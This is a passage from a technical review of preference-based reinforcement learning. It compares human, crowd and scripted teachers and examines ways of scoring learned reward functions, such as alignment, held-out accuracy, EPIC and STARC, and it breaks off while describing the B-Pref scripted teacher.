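A newer comparison, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), uses far fewer labels. It starts from ten labelled pairs per task and has a program label thousands more. The program represents each clip with a video model trained on recordings of everyday human activities. It then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones using optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total difference between clips. If the first clip in a new pair mostly matches preferred clips and the second mostly matches rejected ones, the program labels the first as preferred.

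In the main experiments, a scripted teacher gives the ten labels. For the comparison with people, four participants without a robotics background labelled the robot-arm tasks, while Kim and colleagues had made the hopper and walker labels for their own paper. Luu and colleagues also trained robots on a reward that is always zero and so contains no information about the task. The last column of the table gives those robots' scores. "Expert mix" means equal parts of expert and half-trained behaviour, and "practice" means the record of a robot that is still learning.

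| Task | People | Script | People's score | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert mix | 2023 authors | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker, practice | 2023 authors | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker, expert mix | 2023 authors | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Open a door | Four novices | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Open a drawer | Four novices | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Slide a plate | Four novices | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
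| Sweep into a hole | Four novices | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The paper's text refers to six data sets, but its table has seven rows. The table also lists the same average and the same spread between runs for the scripted teacher on two tasks, sliding the plate and sweeping. The main results have the same average for both tasks but a larger spread for sweeping, so the matching spread in the table is probably a copying error. The averages of 78.6 and 75.5 are correct for the seven rows.

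More than three quarters of the total gap comes from one row, the walker with the expert mix. Without it, the average gap shrinks from about 3 points to less than 1. The four novices averaged 67.2, almost the same as the script's 67.6. The novices and the researchers labelled different tasks, so these results don't show that novices teach better.

Robots trained on recorded behaviour tend to stay close to what the recordings show, so they can do quite well without knowing the goal. The zero-reward column shows that they average 54.2 even when every reward is zero. The scripted teacher added about 24 points to that, and people added about 21, or 87% as much. On the walker with the expert mix, human labels led to a lower score than a zero reward did.

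That result may have depended more on the number of labels than on who gave them, so it needn't mean that the authors labelled the walker badly. Kim and colleagues had used their full set of 100 labels for the same recordings, and even their plain reward model scored 108.3. With only ten labels, one unusual answer makes up a tenth of the evidence, and the matching step spreads its influence to many other pairs.

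Luu and colleagues also left out a data set on which people had an advantage. They used human labels for the hopper's practice record even in their main benchmark, because scripted labels were ineffective with every method, no matter how many they supplied. But Kim and colleagues had compared the two teachers on the same data set, and the scripted teacher did better with all three reward models. The results may conflict because the two papers used different learners, but neither paper explains the contradiction.

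### Why people and the script disagree

Sometimes a person wants something different from what the task reward measures. The walker's reward counts forward speed, effort and staying upright. Kim and colleagues, acting as the teachers, made it a rule to mark down a walker that slipped or ran on one leg, even if it had travelled further. A learner that follows such labels may give up some speed for a better gait and so score lower on the task reward. That lower score reflects the teacher's choice, which is a problem for any test that scores people by a reward they weren't using.

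People also weigh moments differently. Kim and colleagues suspected that a striking moment can decide a human judgement, and the weights learned by their model, Preference Transformer, jump when the ant turns towards the goal or flips over. This is consistent with the worse results of the two models that count every moment equally. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Preference Transformer also scored far above the plain model in the maze when the labels came from a script that only adds up rewards. Kim and colleagues think the model's use of the past produces a reward that is easier to learn from, whether the teacher is a person or a script.

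Instructions can bring people closer to the script in this respect. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happened within the clip and, for the video games, to ignore how the program had got into its situation. For the reaching arm, they said that being near the target for a while and then far away was worse than staying at a medium distance throughout. A person following these rules would judge roughly as a return-based teacher does. The rules may partly explain the small gap in that study, since the 2023 instructions for the maze were nearly the opposite and disagreement was high.

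Mistakes are the most obvious explanation, but nobody has measured how much of the difference they cause. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling errors and inconsistency between contractors may explain the weaker human results on video games. They also suggest that timing may matter, even when the labels are correct. The learner requests fewer labels as training goes on, and the scripted teacher always supplied them on time, but the contractors worked at an uneven pace. Too many of their labels could therefore cover a short stretch of training. A scripted teacher that gave perfect answers at the contractors' recorded times would have separated the effect of timing from that of errors, and it would have required no extra human labour.

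Some clips are also harder for people to judge than others, but this difficulty doesn't affect a scripted teacher. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start the robot with a rough reward, such as the distance between its hand and an object, and use preferences to learn a correction that they add to it. One of their arguments is that the robot then behaves purposefully from early on, which makes its clips easier for people to compare. Their main results, on eight tasks with ten runs each, show large gains over learning from preferences alone. Because the preferences came from a scripted teacher, clearer clips can't explain these gains, which most likely come from the information in the rough reward. Any benefit from clearer clips would be additional, and only tests with people can measure it.

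### When people teach better than the script

The Ant result is the best-known case of people beating a scripted teacher. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to their instructions, which told contractors to prefer a robot standing upright and to use speed to the right only as a tie-breaker. The task reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped the learner less than the contractors' judgements did. A scripted teacher following the same rule might have done just as well, but nobody tested one. The result therefore supports the claim that a short instruction can improve on a reward formula more strongly than the claim that people are better teachers than programs.

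An and colleagues gave their labellers similar guidelines for a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete four chores in order, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. Two other possible chores earn no reward. When two clips showed the same number of correct chores, labellers were to prefer the one with fewer unrewarded chores and, if that was also equal, the one where the robot was partway through another correct chore. The task reward is mostly zero, so a scripted teacher would often rate such pairs as equal. The human labels therefore contain information that is missing from the scripted ones, much like the credit that the Enduro labellers gave for nearly passing a car.

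People can sometimes teach a task for which nobody has a script. Christiano and colleagues taught the hopper to do backflips with 900 answers in less than an hour, and Kim and colleagues got double backflips from 300. Luu and colleagues used five labelled pairs to teach a real robot arm to lift a banana. The arm succeeded in eight of ten attempts, but they had no scripted teacher for comparison. Reward learning exists for tasks like these, but the direct comparisons leave them out because a scripted teacher needs a task reward. People may look slightly worse than scripts partly because researchers can only compare the two on tasks that already have such a reward.

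### How large and how consistent is the gap?

On average, results with people differ modestly from results with a scripted teacher. With ten labels per task, the gap was about 3 points out of 100. In the 2023 comparison, it ranged from 0 to 11 points, depending on the reward model. In 2017, training with people took up to twice as many answers as training with the scripted teacher. For any one task, it is much harder to predict how large the gap will be or which teacher will give better results.

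A single result can establish little, because scores for the same method differ between laboratories. An and colleagues retrained the Preference Transformer and IQL combination on the hopper's practice record with the published code and the same 500 human labels, and got 59.7 where Kim and colleagues had reported 84.5. That 25-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between human and scripted teachers. Scores also vary when there is no teacher. For IQL trained on the task reward with the hopper's expert mix, Kim and colleagues report 73.6, An and colleagues 84.1 and Luu and colleagues 104.5. Comparisons within one paper are safer because both teachers are tested with the same code, but even then the spread between runs is often 10 points or more.

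The spread also leaves out differences between people. Kim and colleagues' eight runs reuse one set of labels, so the variation comes from training alone. Another group of labellers might have produced a different average, and none of these studies had enough teachers to estimate the difference.

The change in ranking is more worrying for benchmarks than the average loss. If every learner lost the same few points with people, a scripted teacher would still identify the best one. In the 2023 results, it failed to do so on the hopper and walker. An and colleagues' CQL baseline shows that the choice of training algorithm can also make a method look much worse under the script than under human labels. Together, these findings show that a researcher who compares learners only with a script can choose one that does worse with people. But both rely heavily on labels that researchers made for their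 own experiments, so they don't show how often rankings would change with ordinary users.

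## What do labels from crowds of non-experts show?

In most of the direct comparisons so far, a handful of people gave the labels, often the researchers themselves. Larger groups become affordable in offline reinforcement learning, where the robot learns only from stored recordings, because later papers can reuse the same human answers. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 people to label 30 sets of recordings and released the results. The sets contain 62,000 comparisons, which would take about 86 hours at five seconds each. That is less than the 111 hours estimated earlier for one modest experiment in which the robots keep producing new clips.

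### From 100 workers to 30 label sets

The workers were between 18 and 45, came from many professions, and had no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. For each of 29 of the sets, they answered 2,000 preference queries about clips lasting two to four seconds. The clips showed simulated running robots, an ant robot in a maze, a robot hand, cars and five Atari games. For the last set, workers made 4,000 comparisons of a walking robot on five separate qualities, including how human its gait looked.

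The instructions were lists of rules. The rules for the walker ranked a normal gait above distance, as Kim and colleagues had done, and used distance to choose between two steady walkers. For the Atari games, workers had to play for at least ten minutes before labelling. The researchers also labelled five example pairs per task and explained their reasoning.

They then used a few questions they had already answered themselves to filter the answers, discarding labels whose accuracy on those questions fell below a threshold. They also checked labels during the work and rewrote the task descriptions when they saw a common problem.

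To test this procedure, the researchers labelled 300 segments from a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Crowd workers then labelled segments from the same task under three conditions: with the written description alone, with the description and the five examples, and with the description, the examples and the filter. Agreement with the researchers' labels rose with each addition and reached 98% in the third condition.

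### Error or honest disagreement?

The filter selects for agreement with the researchers, which is also what the test measures, so a high figure is partly a result of the filtering. The paper gives neither the threshold nor the share of labels that failed it. Yuan and colleagues say openly that the filter is meant to bring the crowd's intent into line with the experts'.

On the left turn, the filter probably removed mostly errors. The rules first favor a car that reaches the finish, then one that stays on the road without crashing, and then the one with the higher average speed. Someone who breaks these rules has misread the clip or the instructions. But whether a walker moves "abnormally" is a matter of judgement, and a worker who tolerates a limp for the sake of speed would fail the same check as one who clicks at random. The 98% comes only from the driving task, so it doesn't show how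 much honest disagreement the filter removed elsewhere. Asking rejected workers the same questions again would help, since those who honestly disagree are more likely than careless workers to repeat their answers.

Another approach keeps every worker and gives more weight to the reliable ones. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, do this without any expert answers. Write $f_i(x_k)$ for worker $i$'s answer to question $k$, with +1 for the first clip and −1 for the second. The crowd's combined answer is

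$$\hat y_k = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \hat v_i\, f_i(x_k)\Big)$$

The weights $\hat v_i$ are the entries of the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which measures how the workers' answers vary together. Suppose worker $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, workers make their mistakes independently, and the first clip is the better one half the time. The covariance between the answers of workers $i$ and $j$ is then $(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$. Reliable workers therefore agree with each other often, while a worker who guesses agrees with others only as often as chance predicts. As long as most workers do better than guessing, their pattern of agreement reveals how reliable each one is.

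If three workers are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their weights are in the proportion 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.2. The first worker therefore always outvotes the other two, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes, from 7 to 15 workers. Most workers had error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted answer was more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by 4 percentage points or less. The gain was larger when the workers differed more in reliability.

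Their test with two opinions bears more directly on the filter. Eleven simulated workers wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of roughly zero. In principle, then, the method can tell a careless worker, whose weight should be near zero, from a consistent dissenter, whose weight should be negative. Later in training, the robot had improved at both goals and the two groups preferred the same clips, so the weights no longer separated them.

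All of these workers were scripted teachers whose errors were independent by design. Real people probably make mistakes on the same hard clips, and the method would then count their shared mistakes as a sign of reliability. The method also needs every worker to answer every question, so labeling 2,000 pairs with 15 workers would take 30,000 answers. Yuan and colleagues describe storing each answer as two segments and one label, a format with no field for a second worker's label or for the worker's identity.

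### Crowd labels against a script

Yuan and colleagues trained robots on both kinds of label with three offline algorithms. IQL and CQL appeared in the comparisons above. The third, TD3BC, improves the policy while penalising departures from the recorded actions. The reward model was either the plain one or a version of Preference Transformer. Scores are on the same 0-to-100 scale as before, and each result averages three runs.

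| Tasks | Algorithm | Plain, script | Plain, crowd | Transformer, script | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots | IQL | 73.7 | 73.29 | 69.9 | 69.09 |
| Running robots | CQL | 50.9 | 50.14 | 52.09 | 55.65 |
| Running robots | TD3BC | 74.8 | 51.86 | 63.33 | 71.76 |
| Maze | IQL | 58.91 | 55.94 | 57.67 | 56.12 |
| Maze | CQL | 29.3 | 37.06 | 45.55 | 50.14 |
| Maze | TD3BC | 28.38 | 23.75 | 21.62 | 25.43 |

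With IQL, the choice of teacher hardly affects the average score for the running robots. Training on the task reward itself gives 81.63. Learning from a scripted teacher's comparisons lowers the average by about eight points, and using a crowd's comparisons instead lowers it by less than one more point.

With TD3BC, the choice of teacher changes which reward model looks better. The plain model leads by 11 points with scripted labels, but the transformer leads by 20 with crowd labels. Each lead holds on seven of the nine recordings. The two smaller reversals in the table, both in the maze, go in the same direction.

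Three runs are very few for such an unstable combination, though. On the walker's expert mix, the plain model with crowd labels averaged 74.5 with a standard deviation of 59.1, as it would if two runs scored near 109 and one near 6. The reversal remains without this recording, but results on other recordings also vary widely between runs, and nobody knows how often more runs would have collapsed.

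Kim and colleagues' own labels had also favoured Preference Transformer, but the crowd labels do not reproduce that result on the four hopper and walker recordings where they used IQL. With their labels, Preference Transformer beat the plain model by 83.7 to 62.4. With the crowd labels, also using IQL, the plain model won by 89.5 to 74.9. That whole lead comes from the hopper's practice record, where the plain model scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.65. The same record accounts for the crowd labels' apparent advantage over scripted labels with CQL and the transformer. The crowd labels scored 52.97 on it and the scripted labels 2.08, and without it the scripted labels are ahead by about two points.

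The crowd results confirm that changing the teacher can change the ranking of reward models, but they don't establish that human labels generally favour transformers. Yuan and colleagues go further, suggesting that scripted labels are short-sighted and that people take a wider view. If that were the main difference, the plain model with TD3BC should not have lost 23 points when human labels replaced scripted ones.

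### Games, cars and a robot hand

On the Atari games, crowd labels did better than scripted ones in all five cases, but three of the differences are tiny compared with the spread between runs. The gap was larger in Qbert, where crowd labels led to a score of about 11,300 and scripted labels to about 8,200. It was also larger in Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The scores there were 33.5 and 3.0, and training with the game's own score as the reward gave 79.9. Yuan and colleagues think people notice details that the score doesn't reflect. A more specific guess is that the score often doesn't change during a two-second clip of Breakout, so a script has nothing to compare, but a person can see that the paddle is about to miss the ball.

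In the driving tasks, cars succeeded in 71% of attempts with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with the task reward. The crowd beat the task reward only on the left turn, where crowd labels reached 70%, scripted labels 52% and the task reward 53%. It fell behind the task reward in the other two tasks. The researchers had built the task reward from eight terms and adjusted it several times, while the workers followed a short list of rules. Those rules put finishing without a crash first, which is close to what the success rate measures. The task reward also counts distance, time and choice of lane, so a script that adds these terms up can give the higher rating to a fast car that is about to fail. As with Christiano and colleagues' Ant task, nobody tested a script that follows the workers' rules.

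There is much less evidence on manipulation. The labelled recordings show a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. On the four door and hammer recordings, no teacher produced a score much above 10, and the task reward did no better, so these recordings provide no evidence about human teachers. On the two pen recordings, with IQL, the crowd's labels led to slightly higher scores in three of four comparisons, but the spreads mostly exceed 10 points. The paper also gives crowd scores for three recordings of expert hand behaviour, although its list of label sets does not include those recordings.

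None of the 30 sets comes from a real robot. Human comparisons of real attempts exist, such as those Torne and colleagues collected for folding and table setting, but they were used to teach a new method, not to compare crowds with scripts. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) used recordings from real robot arms, but created the preferences by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one and always preferring the success. Only three tasks had enough attempts of both kinds. Such labels are useful for training, but they cannot represent a person's preference for a gentle failure over a reckless success.

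### One label set, many papers

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, replace both kinds of reward model with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. This model gives high rewards to moments of behaviour that resemble those in preferred clips. Because the crowd labels had already been released, Pang and colleagues could test their method without new labellers. They trained on those labels and compared their results with the scores that Yuan and colleagues had published.

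Reusing scores and labels saves work but carries risks. Copied scores keep their defects, so a new method that beats 51.86 with TD3BC may have beaten an average that a few failed runs pulled down. Ten papers that use these labels also don't amount to ten independent tests with people, because the labels all come from the same workers, who followed the same rules and passed the same filter. A method can become well suited to this crowd without suiting another.

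### When a learner picks its own questions

Zhou and Biyik used the crowd labels to test active query selection, comparing five ways to represent a reward model's uncertainty. Each learner used 60 questions, chosen either at random or for their expected information gain. Their own method models uncertainty only in a small subspace of the network's parameters, which makes it quick to update after each answer.

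The simulated teacher followed the Bradley-Terry model, as the learners assumed, and made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of pairs. With this teacher, choosing questions actively was significantly better than choosing them at random for three of the five methods, but not for the study's own method (p = 0.077). With the crowd labels, active selection did not beat random selection for any method, and all five methods predicted people's answers poorly.

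The authors suspect that the crowd mixes several preferences, which a learner designed for one annotator can't represent. They may be right, but they didn't test this, and the filtering gives some reason to doubt it. If filtering brought workers as close to the researchers on the running robots as it did on the left turn, little disagreement should remain. The rules themselves could be the problem. A worker who puts posture first and considers distance only between steady walkers is not adding up rewards, so even one perfectly consistent worker might be hard to fit.

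A simpler explanation is that the learners had far fewer pairs to choose from. In the simulated tests, they could ask the script about any of 150,000 pairs, but a crowd set contains answers to only 2,000. If those were a random sample of the 150,000, they would include on average fewer than one of the 60 most informative pairs. Active selection could therefore help with real people and still show no benefit in this test.

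Yuan and colleagues avoided this limit by collecting 100 new answers for each way of choosing questions. On the hopper's practice record, the robot scored 63.28 with questions on which several reward models disagreed and 42.75 with random questions. They report a similar gain in a maze, but two of the three maze scores and their spreads are identical to results elsewhere in the paper for robots trained on the full crowd labels, one of them with a different algorithm. Those are probably copying errors. Without the maze results, the evidence for active selection is weak because it comes from three runs on one practice record. The test is still of the better kind, because people answered the questions that the learner actually chose.

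### What stored answers leave out

Stored answers also can't cover new behaviour that a robot discovers by practising, a problem Christiano and colleagues encountered in Pong. Offline algorithms limit this problem by keeping the robot close to recorded behaviour, so a good offline score doesn't show that the same reward would work if the robot could explore freely.

The teacher can't adapt to the robot either. Someone who watches a robot improve may become stricter, lose patience or work out which answers help it most. The workers saw short clips from other people's recordings, and their answers had no effect on the next clip. The labels therefore can't show whether a person would teach differently after seeing the robot misunderstand them, or whether a better explanation from the robot would have changed their answers.

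The labelling software that Yuan and colleagues released can also collect answers while a robot trains. They used it to teach a simulated walker repeated front flips with 200 human answers, retraining the reward model after every 50. Stored labels can't reproduce this setting, but the flips were a demonstration, with no scripted teacher or second group of people for comparison.

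## How is a learned reward scored when the person's true reward is unknown?

An experimenter can compare a reward learned from a scripted teacher with the one the script used. A person's reward function is unknown, so researchers use other measures for rewards learned from people, and a robot that behaves badly can score well on any of them. The measures used with scripted teachers also have problems.

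### When the true reward is known

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed how researchers in human-robot interaction score reward learners. Much of that field treats the reward of a robot's path $T$ as a weighted sum of features,

$$R(T, w) = w \cdot \phi(T)$$

where $\phi(T)$ lists measurable qualities of the path, such as its length, and the weights $w$ express how much the user cares about each. Most measures fall into two classes. Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights $w'$ with the true weights $w$. Alignment, for example, is the cosine of the angle between them:

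$$\alpha(w', w) = \frac{w' \cdot w}{\lVert w' \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the learned and true weights have the same proportions. Reward-based measures instead use the true reward the robot collects when it follows the path that is best under the learned weights. Relative reward is this amount as a share of the best possible reward, and regret is how far it falls short of the best possible reward.

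Suppose a robot carries hot coffee across a room. A path loses reward for each metre travelled and for each camera frame in which the mug is close to somebody. The person's true weights are 0.9 per metre and 0.1 per frame, and the robot has learned 0.97 and 0.03. The alignment is 0.997, which looks almost perfect.

| Path | Metres | Frames near people | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
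| Around the room | 20 | 0 | 18 | 19.4 |
| Between the chairs | 10 | 300 | 39 | 18.7 |

The robot goes between the chairs because that path has the lower learned cost, but its true cost to the person is more than twice that of the better path. A robot that had learned weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have an alignment of only 0.89 but would take the better path. Alignment also depends on the units. At 30 frames per second, measuring time in seconds instead of frames lowers the first robot's alignment from 0.997 to 0.86, although its path doesn't change.

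Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that no alignment short of exactly 1 limits the loss. A short calculation shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the features of the best path minus those of the robot's path, with costs counted as negative. The robot rated its own path at least as highly, so $w' \cdot \Delta \le 0$, and therefore

$$w \cdot \Delta \;\le\; (w - w') \cdot \Delta$$

The left side is the true loss, which is 21 in the coffee example, and the right side is 21.7. Each weight is off by only 0.07, but the paths differ by 300 frames, and alignment does not limit that difference.

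Reward-based measures capture the loss, but only for the situation in which the robot was tested. In one of Wilde and Alonso-Mora's examples, a robot drives along smooth curves to a goal, and the user cares equally about a short path and a gentle one. One estimate of the weights puts 0.4 on length and 0.6 on gentleness, and another reverses these numbers. Both have an alignment of 0.98. For one goal position, the estimate that favours gentleness has a relative reward of 0.98 and the other has 0.92. When the goal moves, the first falls to 0.95 and the second rises to 1. (The published table prints ".1" for this last value, but the returns next to it are equal, so it should be 1.) A second theorem shows that, however high the relative reward is in training, there are test situations in which it is not guaranteed to stay above zero.

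Because worst cases may be rare, the researchers also drew random weights for three tasks and treated each set of weights as an estimate of another. The average correlation between alignment and relative reward was only 0.41 to 0.45. The relative rewards in training and test situations had an average correlation of 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. No learner produced these estimates, so the correlations could be higher or lower for the errors that learners actually make.

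The obvious remedy is to test in several situations, as *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) did by reporting regret across different test environments alongside the comparison of weights. This still requires the true weights, so *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) uses alignment and relative reward only in simulations, not in user studies.

### Scoring human-taught robots by the task reward

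Studies that compared human teachers with scripted ones mostly avoided this difficulty by using the task reward to score the robots trained by each. This penalises teachers whose goals differ from the task reward, as Kim and colleagues' did when they prioritised the walker's gait over its distance.

Suppose the designer of the coffee task wrote a reward that subtracts 1 per metre and ignores people, but the teacher wants the robot to keep its distance from them. A learner that learns this preference goes around the room and scores −20, while one that misses it goes between the chairs and scores −10. The task reward gives the better score to the learner that failed, so a method's score will fall as it gets better at learning from this teacher.

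The gap in score between human and scripted teachers therefore reflects both mistakes in teaching and differences in goals, and the score doesn't show how much each contributes. A difference in goals can also raise the score, as when contractors' preference for an upright Ant robot increased its task reward. Researchers could check for such a difference by showing the teacher the robot they taught next to one trained on the task reward. If the teacher prefers the robot with the lower score, at least part of the gap comes from a difference in goals.

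### Predicting answers the learner has not seen

Researchers can measure accuracy on held-out preferences without a reference reward. They set aside some of the person's answers, train on the rest, and count how often the learned reward gives the higher return to the segment the person chose.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that high accuracy can guarantee little. They trained reward models on 52,326 preferences from a scripted teacher in three simulated tasks, then trained robots on the learned rewards and, for comparison, on the true ones. They averaged the results over three runs.

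| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The robots failed because the learned reward scored some behaviour too highly, not because they were poorly trained. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the robot trained on the true reward scored only 124 under the same learned reward.

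In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. Suppose it stops 30, 10 or 0 centimetres in front of the mouth in three recordings. A reward based on distance from the mouth ranks these correctly, and so does a mistaken reward based on position along a line, where smaller is better. The two differ only when the spoon is behind the mouth. At 20 centimetres behind, its position is −20, which the mistaken reward rates above a successful feeding. Few recordings contain such a position, so the error hardly affects how accurately the reward ranks them. But a robot that maximises the reward will move towards such positions, and Tien and colleagues' robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

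Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in general terms in *STARC*. A test set can show that a learned reward is accurate only on behaviour like that in the test set, and optimising the reward changes the behaviour.

Held-out accuracy can still be useful, however. In simulated manipulation tasks, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of learned rewards on held-out recordings and the performance of robots trained with those rewards. It measured accuracy by the average error in the predicted reward, not the share of preferences predicted correctly. The two results are compatible, because accuracy can help to rank reward models without guaranteeing that any of them is safe to optimise.

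Human labels contain errors, so even a perfect reward model can't score 100% on them. If a person answers one pair in five wrongly at random, a perfect model will score about 80%, and a model that scores 78% may be nearly perfect or may have a serious flaw that accounts for the missing two points. The score also depends on the pairs chosen, since a test full of obvious failures is easier than one full of near-ties. Including clips of the finished robot in the held-out set would help. In the feeding task, a person who saw the spoon behind somebody's head would have exposed the error with one answer.

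### Asking people to judge the finished robot

Researchers can also ask people whether they like the result. In its user study, *I Know What You Meant* (2020) showed participants what the robot had learned and asked them to rate it on seven-point scales. It also calculated error and regret against a "true" reward, which requires treating some reward as the participant's own. Ratings avoid that assumption, but people use scales differently, so a lenient rater's 5 may describe worse behaviour than a strict rater's 4.

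RoboArena, a project that tests robots at several sites, combines ratings with comparisons. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes the procedure. An evaluator chooses a task, and the system runs several randomly selected policies on the same robot from similar starting positions, without revealing which is which. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100, then says which of two attempts was better and explains why. Tian and colleagues used the scores only to rank attempts at the same task, so it matters less that some evaluators are stricter than others.

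They used these rankings to test general-purpose robot reward models, which other researchers often score without human judgements. One such score, value-order correlation, measures whether a model's predicted values rise in frame order over a video of an expert. A model can score well just by recognising progress. In one of Tian and colleagues' recordings, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl that the instructions told it to avoid. The predicted rewards keep rising, although a person watching would lower the score for the collision.

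In a blind side-by-side comparison, judges don't need to agree on a scale and can't favour a method they know. But a robot can win every comparison and still perform badly if its rivals are worse. The results also depend on which clips are compared. RoboArena's evaluators compare attempts that show a meaningful difference, so the share of wins among those pairs is weak evidence of how often the policies would be hard to tell apart. The judge may also have a different goal from the teacher.

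Judging a learned reward by the robot's behaviour can also give the wrong answer, whether the judgement comes from a rating, a comparison or the task reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C. A robot that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B still goes to A, and the user is happy. If A later becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the worst outcome. A robot can also behave badly with a correct reward because its training failed, and a person who rates its behaviour can't tell this from a wrong reward.

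### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing reward functions directly, without training a robot. The difficulty is that rewards with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing. Neither does potential shaping, which adds a payment for moving to a more promising situation and takes it back for moving away. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first cancels any shaping:

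$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and arrives in $s'$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the average runs over randomly drawn situations $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of moves:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1, R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

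The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of about 0.22. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret of a robot that optimises one reward perfectly and is scored with the other, as long as the chosen moves cover what the robot will do.

The choice of movements used to measure the distance between two rewards matters in practice. In a simulated maze, a reward learned from scripted preferences had a distance of 0.069 from the true reward, and a robot trained on it scored −5.57, close to the −5.19 from training on the true reward. The researchers also built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Mirage's distance was only 0.017 when measured on random movements, which rarely reach that spot, but a robot trained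 on it scored −30.4. When measured on a mix of random and expert movements, its distance rose to 0.397.

Skalse and colleagues developed a family of successors called STARC (standardised reward comparison):

$$d(R_1, R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\; \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

The function $c$ removes shaping and any differences that average out over the environment's responses to actions. Dividing by the size $n$ removes the scale, and $m$ measures the remaining distance. They proved that a small STARC distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, relative to the range of returns the robot could earn, and that EPIC lacks this guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, another earlier distance that takes the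 environment into account. In a continuous robot-arm task, however, sampling errors led to an estimated distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards in the expected order.

EPIC and STARC need a reference reward, which a human teacher can't provide. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in reward on a large set of human data, but how far it is from the person's reward remains unknown. They also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees, but methods that share a wrong model of people may agree on a wrong reward.

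Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the reference reward with a person's ranking of behaviours. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

where $P$ counts the pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, $Q$ the pairs they rank oppositely, and $X$ and $Y$ the pairs that only the reward or only the person ties. In their example, a car can drive safely, take a gamble that ends in a crash one time in ten, stay parked, or crash. The reward values these at 10, 4, 0 and −50. A person would probably rather stay parked than gamble, but agrees with the reward on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It counts all disagreements equally, although this one determines whether a car that can't drive safely should set off at all.

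In a study with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, participants chose the reward function that trained better robots 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% when they also saw each function's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. But the expert ranking used to calculate the coefficients came from the task's own evaluation metric, which also determined which choices were correct. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the expert agrees with the metric, but it didn't test how well the coefficient works for a person who disagrees. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines the coefficient for a set of human preferences, while *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) calculates it against the benchmark's reward. The second use has the same problem as the coffee robot example, because a reward that perfectly matched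 a teacher who disagreed with the benchmark would get a lower score.

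## Can adding human-like errors make a scripted teacher realistic?

An experimenter who wants both human-like answers and exact scoring can have a program answer from the task reward, then add errors to its answers. Whether this scripted teacher resembles a person depends on which errors the experimenter adds and where the settings for those errors come from.

### The B-Pref teacher

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref around one short program that can act as many different teachers. Given two segments, it works through four steps:

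1. If even the better segment's return is below a skip threshold, the teacher discards the query, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding.
2. If the two returns differ by less than an equal threshold, the teacher calls a tie.
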